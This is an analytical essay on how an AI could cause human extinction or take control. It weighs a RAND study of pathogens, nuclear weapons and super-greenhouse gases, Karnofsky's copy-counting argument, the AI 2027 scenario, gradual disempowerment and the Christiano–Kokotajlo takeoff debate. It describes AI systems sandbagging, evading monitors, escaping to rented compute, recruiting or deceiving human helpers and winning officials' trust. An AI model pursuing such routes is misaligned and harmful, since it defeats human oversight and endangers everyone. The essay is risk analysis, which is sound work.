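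The team concluded that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. Making the disease deadlier would not help it reach them, so the AI would have to find another way to infect or kill them.

The team did not consider ordinary climate change an extinction threat, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. An AI would have to arrange their production without international monitors stopping it.

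This is the only scenario in which industrial output is a major obstacle. A few hundred megatons is less than the world's annual plastic production, but the plastics industry is one of the largest. An industry a hundredth of its size might need most of a century to make that much. The chemistry exists today, but the AI would need control of a great deal of production or a very long time without intervention.

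The results do not fit the hypothesis well. The team tested whether AI could be a conclusive threat and found two routes that it could not dismiss. Vermeer considered extinction by AI extremely difficult and thought that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but also wrote that it was "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

An AI could also combine several methods. The combination would be deadlier than any single disaster, but the same people would tend to survive each one. For example, a remote island that escapes an epidemic because few people visit it is also an unlikely target for a warhead. If three disasters each spared one person in a thousand, and each struck people at random, only about eight people would survive all three, but this overlap means that the actual number would be much higher.

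### Whether all four requirements are necessary

The RAND team derived four requirements for extinction from these scenarios. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide, and the ability to keep operating without people. The claim that it would need all four is strong, and some of the requirements are better supported than others.

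An AI without the objective of killing everyone could still take part in an attempt at extinction if it faithfully followed instructions from a person who had that objective. Extinction might also happen without anyone intending it. People have driven many species extinct while only trying to farm or build, and a machine economy large enough to change the planet's surface or climate might do the same to people. This would require far more industry than exists now, so it does not undermine what Vermeer's team concluded about present means. With those means, somebody would have to keep pursuing the survivors after the first disaster. An AI that killed people only to end their resistance might have no reason to continue once the resistance was over.

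Someone or something has to launch a missile or run a chemical plant, but it might not be the AI. If a false warning led a government to launch its missiles, officials would control the weapons throughout. The ability to break into computer systems, which OpenAI now rates Critical, could give an AI more direct control. But exploiting a software flaw may not give it control of the equipment behind the software, which may have manual controls or no outside connection.

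An AI with enough robots would have less need to persuade people to help it. In the full study, the RAND team held that an AI could carry out the disease scenario itself only if generally capable robots were widespread. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that studies threats to humanity, objected that an AI could hire people or convince them to do the work. If so, people could replace robots at the start. They would be less useful later, because they might stop once they understood the plan and would eventually be among its victims.

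Hiding matters as long as people can still stop the plan. A sudden attack would require less concealment than producing hundreds of megatons of gas, which could take years. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. These results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall. The results show a limited ability to hide from one company's monitors, and hiding a project on RAND's scale from every government would be far harder.

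Google treats a weaker form of the same ability as a warning sign. A model reaches one of Google's warning levels when it understands its situation and can circumvent basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This threshold is much lower than RAND's, because a model could reach it without being able to deceive anyone for long.

The requirement that today's AI most clearly fails to meet is operating without people. Vermeer includes it because killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse, when nobody would be repairing power lines or replacing computers. An AI would need to keep working only until it had finished, which might take months or years. If it aimed to cause extinction but not to survive afterwards, stockpiled fuel and spare parts might be enough. Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which could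 keep running and multiplying indefinitely, would have to meet a much higher standard.

The greenhouse gases raise a further difficulty for this requirement, because they would go on trapping heat for centuries whether or not the AI was still running. Survivors might find shelter or ways to remove the gases, and the AI might have to keep running to stop them. But if the team was right that the heat would leave nowhere to live, the deaths would not obviously depend on the AI's survival. The need for follow-up is clearer in the disease scenario, where isolated communities could otherwise wait in safety.

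Deliberate extinction by disease, the route closest to existing means, therefore seems to need some version of all four requirements. Vermeer assigned all four to the AI, but people could supply some of them, particularly the objective and the access to physical systems. An AI that lacked those two could still be dangerous if used by a group that had them. It would be harder for people to take on the task of finding survivors after a collapse, when there would be no working society to help.

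### If an AI already had control

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to the study is that an AI could take control first, rather than begin by killing everyone. According to the Observatory, people who seize power by force usually show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, without killing the whole population. Once in control, an AI that wanted people dead could use any means and take as long as it liked.

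The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about 0.013 percent. The country then surrendered. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people. On this reasoning, an AI might take control by killing thousands of times fewer people than extinction would.

The ratio is not a reliable guide. When the bombers reached Rotterdam, German troops had already been fighting in the country for four days and could occupy it as soon as the government gave up. German air raids over the following months killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, but no invasion followed and Britain did not surrender. People who believed that an AI intended to kill them all would also have little to gain by surrendering. The Observatory's argument separately needs a good explanation of how an AI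 might gain control without an army, through institutions and willing helpers.

If an AI could gain control, much of RAND's analysis would change. The AI would no longer have to hide a large chemical industry from inspectors, because it could direct them. It could search for isolated communities over decades instead of having to infect them before they understood the danger. It might order some people to build what it lacked, including the machines that would later replace them. The calculations about survivors would be the same, but the survivors would no longer have the time and freedom of action that RAND assumed.

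Under this objection, extinction still has the same requirements, but an AI could meet them after people have lost the ability to fight back. An AI in control would still need a reason to kill everyone, the physical means to do it, and a way to finish without its last human workers. The point of no return could therefore come before these requirements are met.

The Observatory also criticized the team for considering only three routes, though this criticism alone does not show that an easier route exists. But the Observatory agreed with the decision to study what AI could do separately from what it would want, and thought the full study gave more reason for concern than Vermeer's public summary of it.

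Vermeer and the Observatory disagree most about what to do. Vermeer opposed shutting down AI development over a possible but highly uncertain catastrophe, because people would lose its benefits. Vermeer recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The Observatory called this a "wait and see" approach, which seems a little unfair, since all four measures could begin now and the first three would also help against human attackers. But arms reductions and chemical controls work only while people can enforce them, and an AI that took control first could rebuild the weapons and end the inspections.

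## Taking control by acting through people and institutions

The Existential Risk Observatory's objection to the RAND study holds only if an AI can gain control while people still run the power stations, serve in the armies and repair the computers. An AI might do this deliberately, by getting people to act for it. People can also lose control without any AI trying to take it, as companies and governments stop needing them. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* similarly distinguishes AI systems that actively seize power from AI that makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. The two routes have very different preconditions.

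### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Many accounts of AI takeover begin with a superintelligence. Bostrom, for example, imagined an AI that could hack into computers across the world, manipulate people and develop weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky's blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI no more capable than people could defeat humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

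Karnofsky's argument starts with an AI that can do anything a person could do by working remotely from a computer. Training this AI takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that can afford to train it can also afford to run an enormous number of copies. The copies then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so even more copies can run. Finally, the copies work together against people. Karnofsky assumes this last step and leaves why AIs would do this to other essays.

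If all of this holds, a population of AIs that rivals humanity in numbers and skill is trying to disempower it. Karnofsky compares this to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the Internet, and their distance from Earth would not be very reassuring.

### Counting the copies

Karnofsky took the numbers from "biological anchors", Cotra's report forecasting transformative AI. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation such as a multiplication. Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

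10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years.

The computing power used to train the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That number equals about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky imagined this happening around 2036.

Karnofsky's training figure now looks high for AI that arrives soon. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less. If a run of that size produced human-level AI, the same calculation would give enough compute to run only about 160,000 copies for a year. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace they would take almost five years to reach Karnofsky's figure.

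But a developer can use far more computing than went into one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. Figures in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* imply that one H100 can, in practice, run a little over two of Karnofsky's copies, so all of OpenAI's computing could have run about 4 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales of AI chips by that date at around 20 million H100 equivalents, enough for roughly 50 million copies. Running 300 million copies at once would have taken six times as many chips as the world had. But the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, and it would be large enough if it tripled in each of the next two years.

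The assumption about how much computing each copy needs is the most outdated. Developers now get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer on each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if this increases the computing per task a hundredfold, a developer can run only a hundredth as many copies when a new model is ready. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million.

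Higher running costs also make it harder for the copies to pay for more copies. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents and part of a second one, according to Epoch AI. At Karnofsky's estimate of the running cost, that is no more than about $20,000 a year per copy, which a copy doing skilled work could easily earn. At a hundred times that running cost, each copy would need to earn up to $2 million a year. Forethought suggests that human-level AI might at first cost more than the people it could replace.

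This might only delay the growth in numbers. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At those rates, falling costs would cancel out a hundredfold increase in about eight months to two years.

In 2025, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's potential workforce from its models' output of about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would match that of 80 million people. But in METR's software tests, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on work that took a person an hour, which suggests 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. These "digital workers" could do only the tasks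 that AI could already do, so they were not human-level in Karnofsky's sense.

Other estimates are higher. *Counting AGIs*, for example, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner as expecting perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AGI arrives. A few million copies seems a safer guess for the starting number. They would form an organization about as large as the US armed forces, which would be formidable but could not rival humanity. To do that, they would have to multiply before people stopped them.

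### Money, computing, helpers and time

If it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers, do research and eventually build military equipment. To get one, they would need money, computing power that nobody would switch off, human helpers and enough time before anyone understood what was happening.

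Karnofsky expects the money to come from inventions and financial trading. Millions of skilled workers could invent valuable things. Trading looks less promising, because one trader's unusual profits mostly come from other traders, who would also have AI.

To get computing power, the AIs could exploit security flaws in their developer's servers and use the machines for their own purposes while appearing to do their assigned work. They could also rent servers through human helpers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) found that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorized deployments of this kind, but could not make them very robust against shutdown attempts.

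The danger might exist even if companies ran only a few copies of an AI, because a great deal of computing would then be available for rent, and a single escaped AI could multiply by renting it. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". So far, though, computing is scarce, and an escaped AI would have to outbid paying customers for it. Five large technology companies hold about 71 percent of the world's AI computing, and Epoch AI reports that tight supply raised rental prices by about 30 percent in 2026.

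Human helpers could own the headquarters on paper, making it hard for the authorities to detect. Karnofsky imagines AIs recruiting them with deception, blackmail or a promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. But people can refuse, or accept and later go to the police. Suppose an AI has 100 helpers who know the plan, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that nobody reports it that year is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. An AI would do much better with helpers who thought they were working for an ordinary company, because they would not know there was a plot to refuse or report.

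The AIs would also need to wait until they saw a chance of succeeding. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AI systems cause trouble, but compares them to the early signs of a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they think they might win. Most of the AIs would behave well until then, and people would keep giving them more work and access because it was profitable.

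### Political trust first, robots afterwards

An AI would have no use for a secret headquarters if governments gave it what it needed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe this scenario in detail in *AI 2027*. They later added a note that they do not know exactly when such AI will arrive and that 2027 was only the year they thought most likely, so the order of events matters more than the dates.

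In the story *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that is better than any person at AI research and secretly works against the company. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model, largely because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By December 2027, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, many of whom talk to it for hours every day. The story describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

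In the "race" ending of AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 begins 2028 without a robot army. During that year it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the leading Chinese AI tells its own government the same about the US. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, where human workers build factories to Agent-5's designs, following instructions on their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a single new one, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors.

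People therefore lose control about two and a half years before anyone dies in the attack, and a year before robots become numerous. The Observatory also suggested that extinction would come after the loss of control. The delay gives the AI time to meet RAND's requirement that it be able to continue without people, because people build the robots that replace them.

For events to happen in this order, the people in charge must keep trusting an AI after seeing evidence against it. The vote could easily have gone the other way, and AI 2027 includes another ending, starting from the same point, in which people remain in control. The systems that monitor the AI must also fail. In the story they fail because Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring and Agent-4, which helps to run it, is on Agent-5's side. Finally, people must already want to build the factories, and an arms race makes that much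 more likely.

*AI 2027* claims that its plot would make sense even if its AI, Agent-5, were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This seems too strong, because lobbyists have opponents and often lose, while Agent-5 must keep nearly everyone with the authority to stop it on its side for years. Agent-5's position helps it more than its eloquence does, since it advises most senior officials at once and soon knows everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the government.

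The story also illustrates how intelligence may bring less power than expected. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people thinking. Yet progress in AI algorithms becomes only about 50 times faster, because the copies have to share limited computing power for experiments. Outside the data centre, progress depends even more on steps that can't be sped up by more thinking. New medicines appear every week in 2028, but the US drug regulator still processes them slowly.

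Rivals with their own AI are another obstacle. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using between 10 and 15 percent of the AI computing in operation worldwide, and the five largest developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. An AI that secretly controlled every chip at one company would be heavily outnumbered if other AIs helped people to resist. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power would not help if the AIs cooperated against people. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs have different goals but agree to support each other against humanity, and the AI that replaces them both carries out their compromise. Both arguments depend on rival AIs cooperating, but AIs that could not trust one another might prefer to expose a competitor and let people shut it down.

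People might also use fast technological progress to defend themselves. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) points out that the technology in the scenario could provide air filters inside the body, rapid ways to prepare the immune system for a new disease, and local manufacturing that does not rely on global supply chains. These defenses would make the 2030 attack much harder, but they would be less useful against the events of 2027, when no one uses a weapon. An AI that already ran the factories might also decide who received the filters.

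### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if AI systems make no secret or coordinated attempt to gain power. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without people. Companies need staff, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, every organization has a reason to replace people, who then lose the influence that came from being needed.

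Workers' share of income would fall towards zero. People who owned no companies or land would have little to spend unless somebody gave them money, so producers would have less reason to make what those people want. In culture, AI would write the books, make the films and provide much of the companionship, and ideas could spread even if they weren't good for people.

The state is perhaps the most worrying case. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated country to a "rentier state", whose government is funded by a resource such as oil and so depends less on taxing its citizens. A government that taxed AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also use machines in place of police and soldiers, who can now refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but citizens would have less power to make a government respect the result.

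When people lose some control over the economy, government or culture, their losses in the other two get worse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on political influence, governments can then write laws that favour automation, and AI-made culture can persuade people that these changes are good.

Citizens who saw this coming might resist by reserving certain jobs for people or taxing automated companies while their votes still counted. But a country that did so could fall behind one that did not, so resistance would work best if many countries did it together. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht asks whether people would keep the leverage to defend arrangements that favour them once AI did all the work. His view lies between that of optimists, who think people would hardly need this leverage because there would be plenty for everyone, and that of pessimists, who think the need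 for human labour is what prevents a permanent underclass.

If AI faithfully served a dictator or the owners of AI companies, those few people could keep their power while almost everyone else lost all influence, and the world would remain under human control. For humanity as a whole to lose control, these rulers and owners would have to lose it too, perhaps because those who overruled their AI advisers kept losing to those who followed the advice.

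"Gradual" can also be misleading, since Zvi notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with the usual stories of sudden takeover. But it cannot happen before AI has changed the economy very deeply. A deliberate takeover might not need to wait that long, so the same lasting loss of control has two sets of prerequisites.

| | Deliberate takeover through people | Gradual disempowerment |
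|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Plan, persuade and hide at about human level or better | Replace people in most kinds of work |
| What AI aims at | Gaining power, in a coordinated way | Nothing in particular |
| Where people use AI | In a few powerful institutions, or with access to enough computing | Throughout the economy, culture and the state |
| When robots become necessary | After the AI has gained control | Before people lose control, if their physical work gives them leverage |
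| What could prevent it | Discovery while people can still shut the AI down | Agreement to keep people in essential roles |

Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace human workers, which could happen without faster economic growth. If AI took over every job and worked exactly as fast as people had, output would not rise, but workers' share of income would still fall to zero. In practice, AI cheap enough to replace nearly everyone would probably speed up growth as well. An AI that deliberately sought control would need less job replacement and less growth, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's argument that people could lose control before growth accelerates.

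### What an AI that needs people cannot safely do

Cotra's point that an AI would stop running if it killed the people who maintain it also applies to smaller disasters. An epidemic that killed a tenth of the population could close chip factories and leave power stations short of staff. The AI in *AI 2027* waits until robots can do this work before it releases its biological weapons.

If an AI would stop running soon after civilization was destroyed, its threat to destroy civilization would not be very credible unless people believed it was willing to be destroyed. It could more plausibly threaten one official or one city. Karnofsky suggests that governments might hesitate to attack an AI headquarters with enough destructive power, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today.

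An AI in this position would also have to avoid giving people a reason to stop working all at once. In the story *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gives advice, trades favours and mostly follows the rules. It would behave much like a helpful AI, which is one reason people might never use their power to stop it.

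People would find it difficult to use that power even if they understood the danger. The AI would soon stop if every technician at the power stations supplying its data centres walked out, but a technician who walked out alone would only lose a job. Dictators have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled, and many have stayed in power for decades by paying some of them well, watching the rest and punishing the first to rebel. AI could make surveillance much cheaper. By then, people might also depend on the AI for their incomes or for running hospitals, so a shutdown would hurt them.

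An AI's dependence on human labour would protect people's lives better than it would protect their freedom. The AI would have to keep enough people alive and willing to work, though the number it needed might shrink as machines took over more tasks.

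## Whether growth must speed up before control can be lost

If an AI took control while people still did most of the world's work, the economy might look fairly ordinary at the time. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep advanced AI under human control, considers this unlikely because he expects weaker AI to have transformed the economy already. Kokotajlo thinks people could well lose control before that happens. Ordinary growth figures are therefore good evidence that no AI is about to take over if Christiano is right, but fairly weak evidence if Kokotajlo is.

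### Why weaker AI should transform the economy first

Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* relies partly on investors' incentives. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that would transform the world but couldn't take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Unless every investor overlooks this opportunity, the weaker AI reaches the market first.

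Christiano also thinks that an AI slightly worse than an extraordinary one would produce almost as much economic growth and military capability. He expects AI that can raise growth to around 50 percent a year to arrive some years before AI that can raise it to 100 percent. An AI that tried to seize power would then face governments and companies that already had AI nearly as good.

There are also many more ways for an AI to be useful than to overpower humanity. An AI that translates, keeps books or assists in a laboratory adds to output without threatening any government. If AI acquires abilities in a fairly arbitrary order, the useful ones should produce visible growth before any AI has all the abilities it would need to take control.

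In a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, Christiano described what he expected to see before AI became that dangerous (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected Google to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip production to expand massively and bid up the prices of its inputs. He also expected AI companies' valuations to rise until they could put a significant fraction of world output into research. He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected this to reach trillions. He did not expect steel production to rise, since manufacturers would be busy making computers.

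Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AI will come first, but denies that its effects must be nearly as large as those of the stronger AI that follows. One of his examples is a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting level if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows about 22,000-fold if each is 1.001 times the size. The threshold is a factor of 1. The first reactor was slightly below it an hour before it worked, so an observer would have had an hour's warning. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold.

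An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly while its abilities improved steadily. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing might behave well because it expected its operators to catch it. A slightly better AI that was confident of hiding everything might misbehave, and its operators would have seen only good behaviour until then.

The two also disagree about what to learn from human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains broadly similar to ours but have had nothing like our effect on the world. Christiano argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every generation of AI as useful as possible. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest change in design produced an enormous gain in general ability, so AI developers might come across a similar change.

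So far, AI for programming has developed more as Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted a series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would eventually speed up programming a great deal. By 2026, according to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. This steady improvement does not rule out a later jump, but it makes it harder to argue that AI will do little of value before one.

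Yudkowsky has another reason to expect ordinary economic growth, and it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Governments could already raise output greatly by allowing more migration and housebuilding, but they mostly choose not to, and he expects them to obstruct AI that builds houses too. Flawless machine translation would remove the language barriers to trade but leave the legal ones. He therefore expects growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI that no longer needs anyone's permission kills everybody.

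### Growth and loss of control as separate effects

Kokotajlo's argument also works without a sudden jump. It has three premises:

1. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of advances in AI.
2. They may require different abilities.
3. Each follows the abilities that cause it after a delay, and the delays may differ.

To support the first premise, Kokotajlo considered what else could speed up the world economy. He thought space mining, fusion power and 3D printing might in principle, but were unlikely to within twenty years. On this view, using economic growth to forecast AI is like using global temperatures to forecast how much fossil fuel people will burn.

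The other premises are easier to see with a little algebra. Say that AI gains the abilities needed for faster growth in year *G*, and growth speeds up after a delay of *g* years. AI gains the abilities needed to take control in year *P*, and people pass the point of no return after a delay of *p* years. People lose control first if

*P* + *p* < *G* + *g*.

Suppose the useful abilities arrive in 2028 and take six years to affect growth, while the dangerous abilities arrive in 2030 and take one year to have their effect. People would then lose control in 2031, three years before growth speeds up in 2034, even though the useful abilities arrived first, as Christiano would expect.

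Most of Christiano's case concerns which abilities arrive first, so it also needs growth to speed up soon after they arrive. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that today's AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, and the AI in between will take somewhere between the two. He later told Kokotajlo that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could use and profit from a product before a much better one replaced it.

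History gives some reason to doubt that AI will speed up growth quickly. Businesses had to reorganize at considerable cost to use steam engines, electric motors and computers, and economists have found that such technologies can slow growth at first. AI could shorten this adjustment by doing some of the reorganizing, but it would have less influence over how long court cases and planning disputes take.

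### What the point of no return means

The point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, might be the day a dangerous AI finishes training or the day its developer deploys it. It might also come years earlier, if weaker AI has already sent events in a bad direction. Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence over an extended period.

Christiano objected that the definition depends on what people could have done instead. If they would never have stopped the AI, they arguably passed the point of no return before anyone built it. But if they could summon unprecedented political will, they might still be able to stop it very late. On that more generous definition, Christiano thought the world would most likely see growth of more than 100 percent a year before the point of no return.

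Some of the disagreement about timing is therefore about politics. While an AI still depends on human technicians, people have not physically lost control. But if governments trust the AI and nobody can organize the technicians to walk out, people have in practice lost most of their ability to reduce the risk. Kokotajlo's definition can cover this situation, but growth would probably have to go much further before people became physically unable to resist.

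The practical version seems more useful for judging when to act, but it is harder to date. Historians might argue for decades about whether people could have changed course in a particular year, whereas statisticians measure GWP.

### How people could lose control first

Kokotajlo lists several ways people might pass the point of no return at ordinary rates of economic growth. In one, a sudden takeoff, AI goes quickly from doing nothing important, through doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. Companies would have little time to sell the intermediate versions, so growth would not speed up until shortly after people lost control. Kokotajlo argues that growth would be a poor guide even if the important skills arrived separately, because the dangerous ones might come first.

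Skill at politics or war is his main example of a dangerous ability that could arrive early. Speeding up the world economy means designing and testing new products, building factories and competing with established firms. An AI that advised a political faction would not need to do any of this. It might not even have to win much power, because it could gain time by persuading the authorities to ignore people who wanted more safeguards. For example, if its developer had used a faulty safety method, the AI could support the many respected people who already believed the method worked.

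A high price could also keep AI from speeding up growth before control is lost. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Replacing one full-time worker for 2,000 hours a year would cost $20 million, so hardly any employer would want it. A government could still spend $1 million a day on 100 hours of its advice. This AI could push people past the point of no return before growth sped up, and growth could still pass Christiano's doubling test for a slow takeoff later.

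The period in which AI is dangerous but too expensive for ordinary work might be short, though. If costs kept falling at the rates Epoch AI found, the price would take between eleven months and just under three years to drop from $10,000 an hour to $20. That might be long enough for a political takeover, but not if the AI had many setbacks.

In a cold war, superpowers might also keep their best AI models for military and intelligence work, where the models would add little to measured output. Christiano found this hard to imagine, because a country that used its AI throughout the economy would grow richer and could overtake one that did not. Holding AI back like this would work only if a country had a very large lead, or if extra money would not help its rival for some other reason.

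AI might also make it easier to cause a catastrophe than to speed up growth, because destruction does not require anyone to reorganize an economy. In 2020, Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. But "dozens" seems too high if the catastrophe has to be extinction. The RAND team struggled to find a way to kill everyone with all the world's nuclear weapons, and only nine countries have any.

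Less dramatically, propaganda written by AI could leave people too confused or divided to deal with later dangers. Research could also advance faster than production. Scientists with AI tools might invent a product that could speed up growth, but the same tools might produce something dangerous before factories could make the product in quantity.

When Kokotajlo asked for probabilities, Christiano gave about 25 percent for a fast takeoff, 10 percent for AI gaining the skills for politics or war before it could speed up growth, and 5 percent each for hoarding and for the spread of weapons of mass destruction before growth accelerated. He called the numbers unreliable and made up on the spot, and did not think that most of these developments necessarily meant that people would lose control first. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

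1 − (0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 39 percent.

They overlap, so his estimates imply a lower figure. Even so, Christiano's case supports the view that faster growth would usually come before AI takeover but is not required for it.

### The European conquests

Kokotajlo cites the European conquest of much of the world as a precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually dated from around 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

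Kokotajlo believes the rest of the world had passed a kind of point of no return by 1700. In the year 1000, nobody could have known whether European or Asian powers would dominate, but by 1700 the outcome would have been much harder to change. Individual conquests could also be very quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, which is less time than many products take to win a market.

Christiano has described a slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. About 350 years passed between the first Spanish conquests and the acceleration of economic growth around 1850. Dividing that gap by 10 to 100 gives 3.5 to 35 years in which AI could reshape the world before growth accelerated.

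One weakness of the precedent is that China and most of India were still under Asian rule in 1700. Britain began conquering India in 1757 and did not defeat China until 1842, by which time it had steam-powered gunboats. Europe therefore came to dominate the two largest Asian economies during the industrial revolution, and this outcome may not have been settled by 1700.

Cortés also had help that an AI might lack. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought alongside the Spanish. An AI might find human allies too, but the speed of the conquest is weak evidence of what a small technological advantage could achieve without such help.

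World output is also an odd measure of these conquests, because the conquests affected it. Epidemics and forced labour killed so many people in the Americas that the region produced far less, while silver and trade enriched Spain, so the losses and gains partly cancelled out in the world total. Similarly, an AI's own resources might grow rapidly during a takeover while world output barely changed or even fell.

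Kokotajlo acknowledged that the analogy was far from perfect and that other cases might fit better, and he later said he took seriously an objection to it from Christiano. Still, one example is enough to show that a group can gain lasting power over others before the world economy accelerates, though not how likely this is with AI.

### Whether automating 30 percent of tasks is already dangerous

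In reply to the point that there are many more useful abilities than dangerous ones, Kokotajlo argued that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of the tasks people do, perhaps 30 percent, to speed up world growth. He thought it quite possible that this 30 percent would include everything an AI needed for at least one route to the point of no return.

The number is reasonable for a noticeable acceleration. Suppose AI does 30 percent of all work at almost no cost, and the people who did that work move to the other 70 percent. Output rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 43 percent. If this happens over six years, on top of ordinary growth of 3 percent a year, the economy grows by a little over 9 percent a year, which is about what Kokotajlo meant by noticeably faster growth. If the change took only four years, with the same ordinary growth, output would still rise by only 61 percent.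 To double output in four years, AI would have to take over about 44 percent of the work.

Whether the first 30 percent would include the dangerous tasks depends on the order in which AI learns them. Suppose that one route to control requires three particular abilities, and that AI learns everything in random order. The chance that all three are in the first 30 percent is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. With ten independent routes that each require three abilities, the chance that AI could complete at least one is

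1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰ ≈ 24 percent.

AI has so far been much better at computer work than at physical work, so it does not learn tasks in random order. If computer work makes up half of all tasks, if AI learns it first, and if all the dangerous abilities belong to it, then each of those abilities has a 60 percent chance of being in the first 30 percent of tasks AI learns. The chance that AI has every ability a single route requires by that point rises to 22 percent, and the chance that it has them for at least one of ten routes rises to 91 percent.

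That last figure is too high, because the routes are not really independent. Almost all of them require long-term planning and the ability to avoid detection. If AI learns either skill late, it can use almost none of the routes before then. So Kokotajlo's claim is plausible if planning and concealment develop along with other computer skills, and much less plausible if they are among the hardest things for AI to learn.

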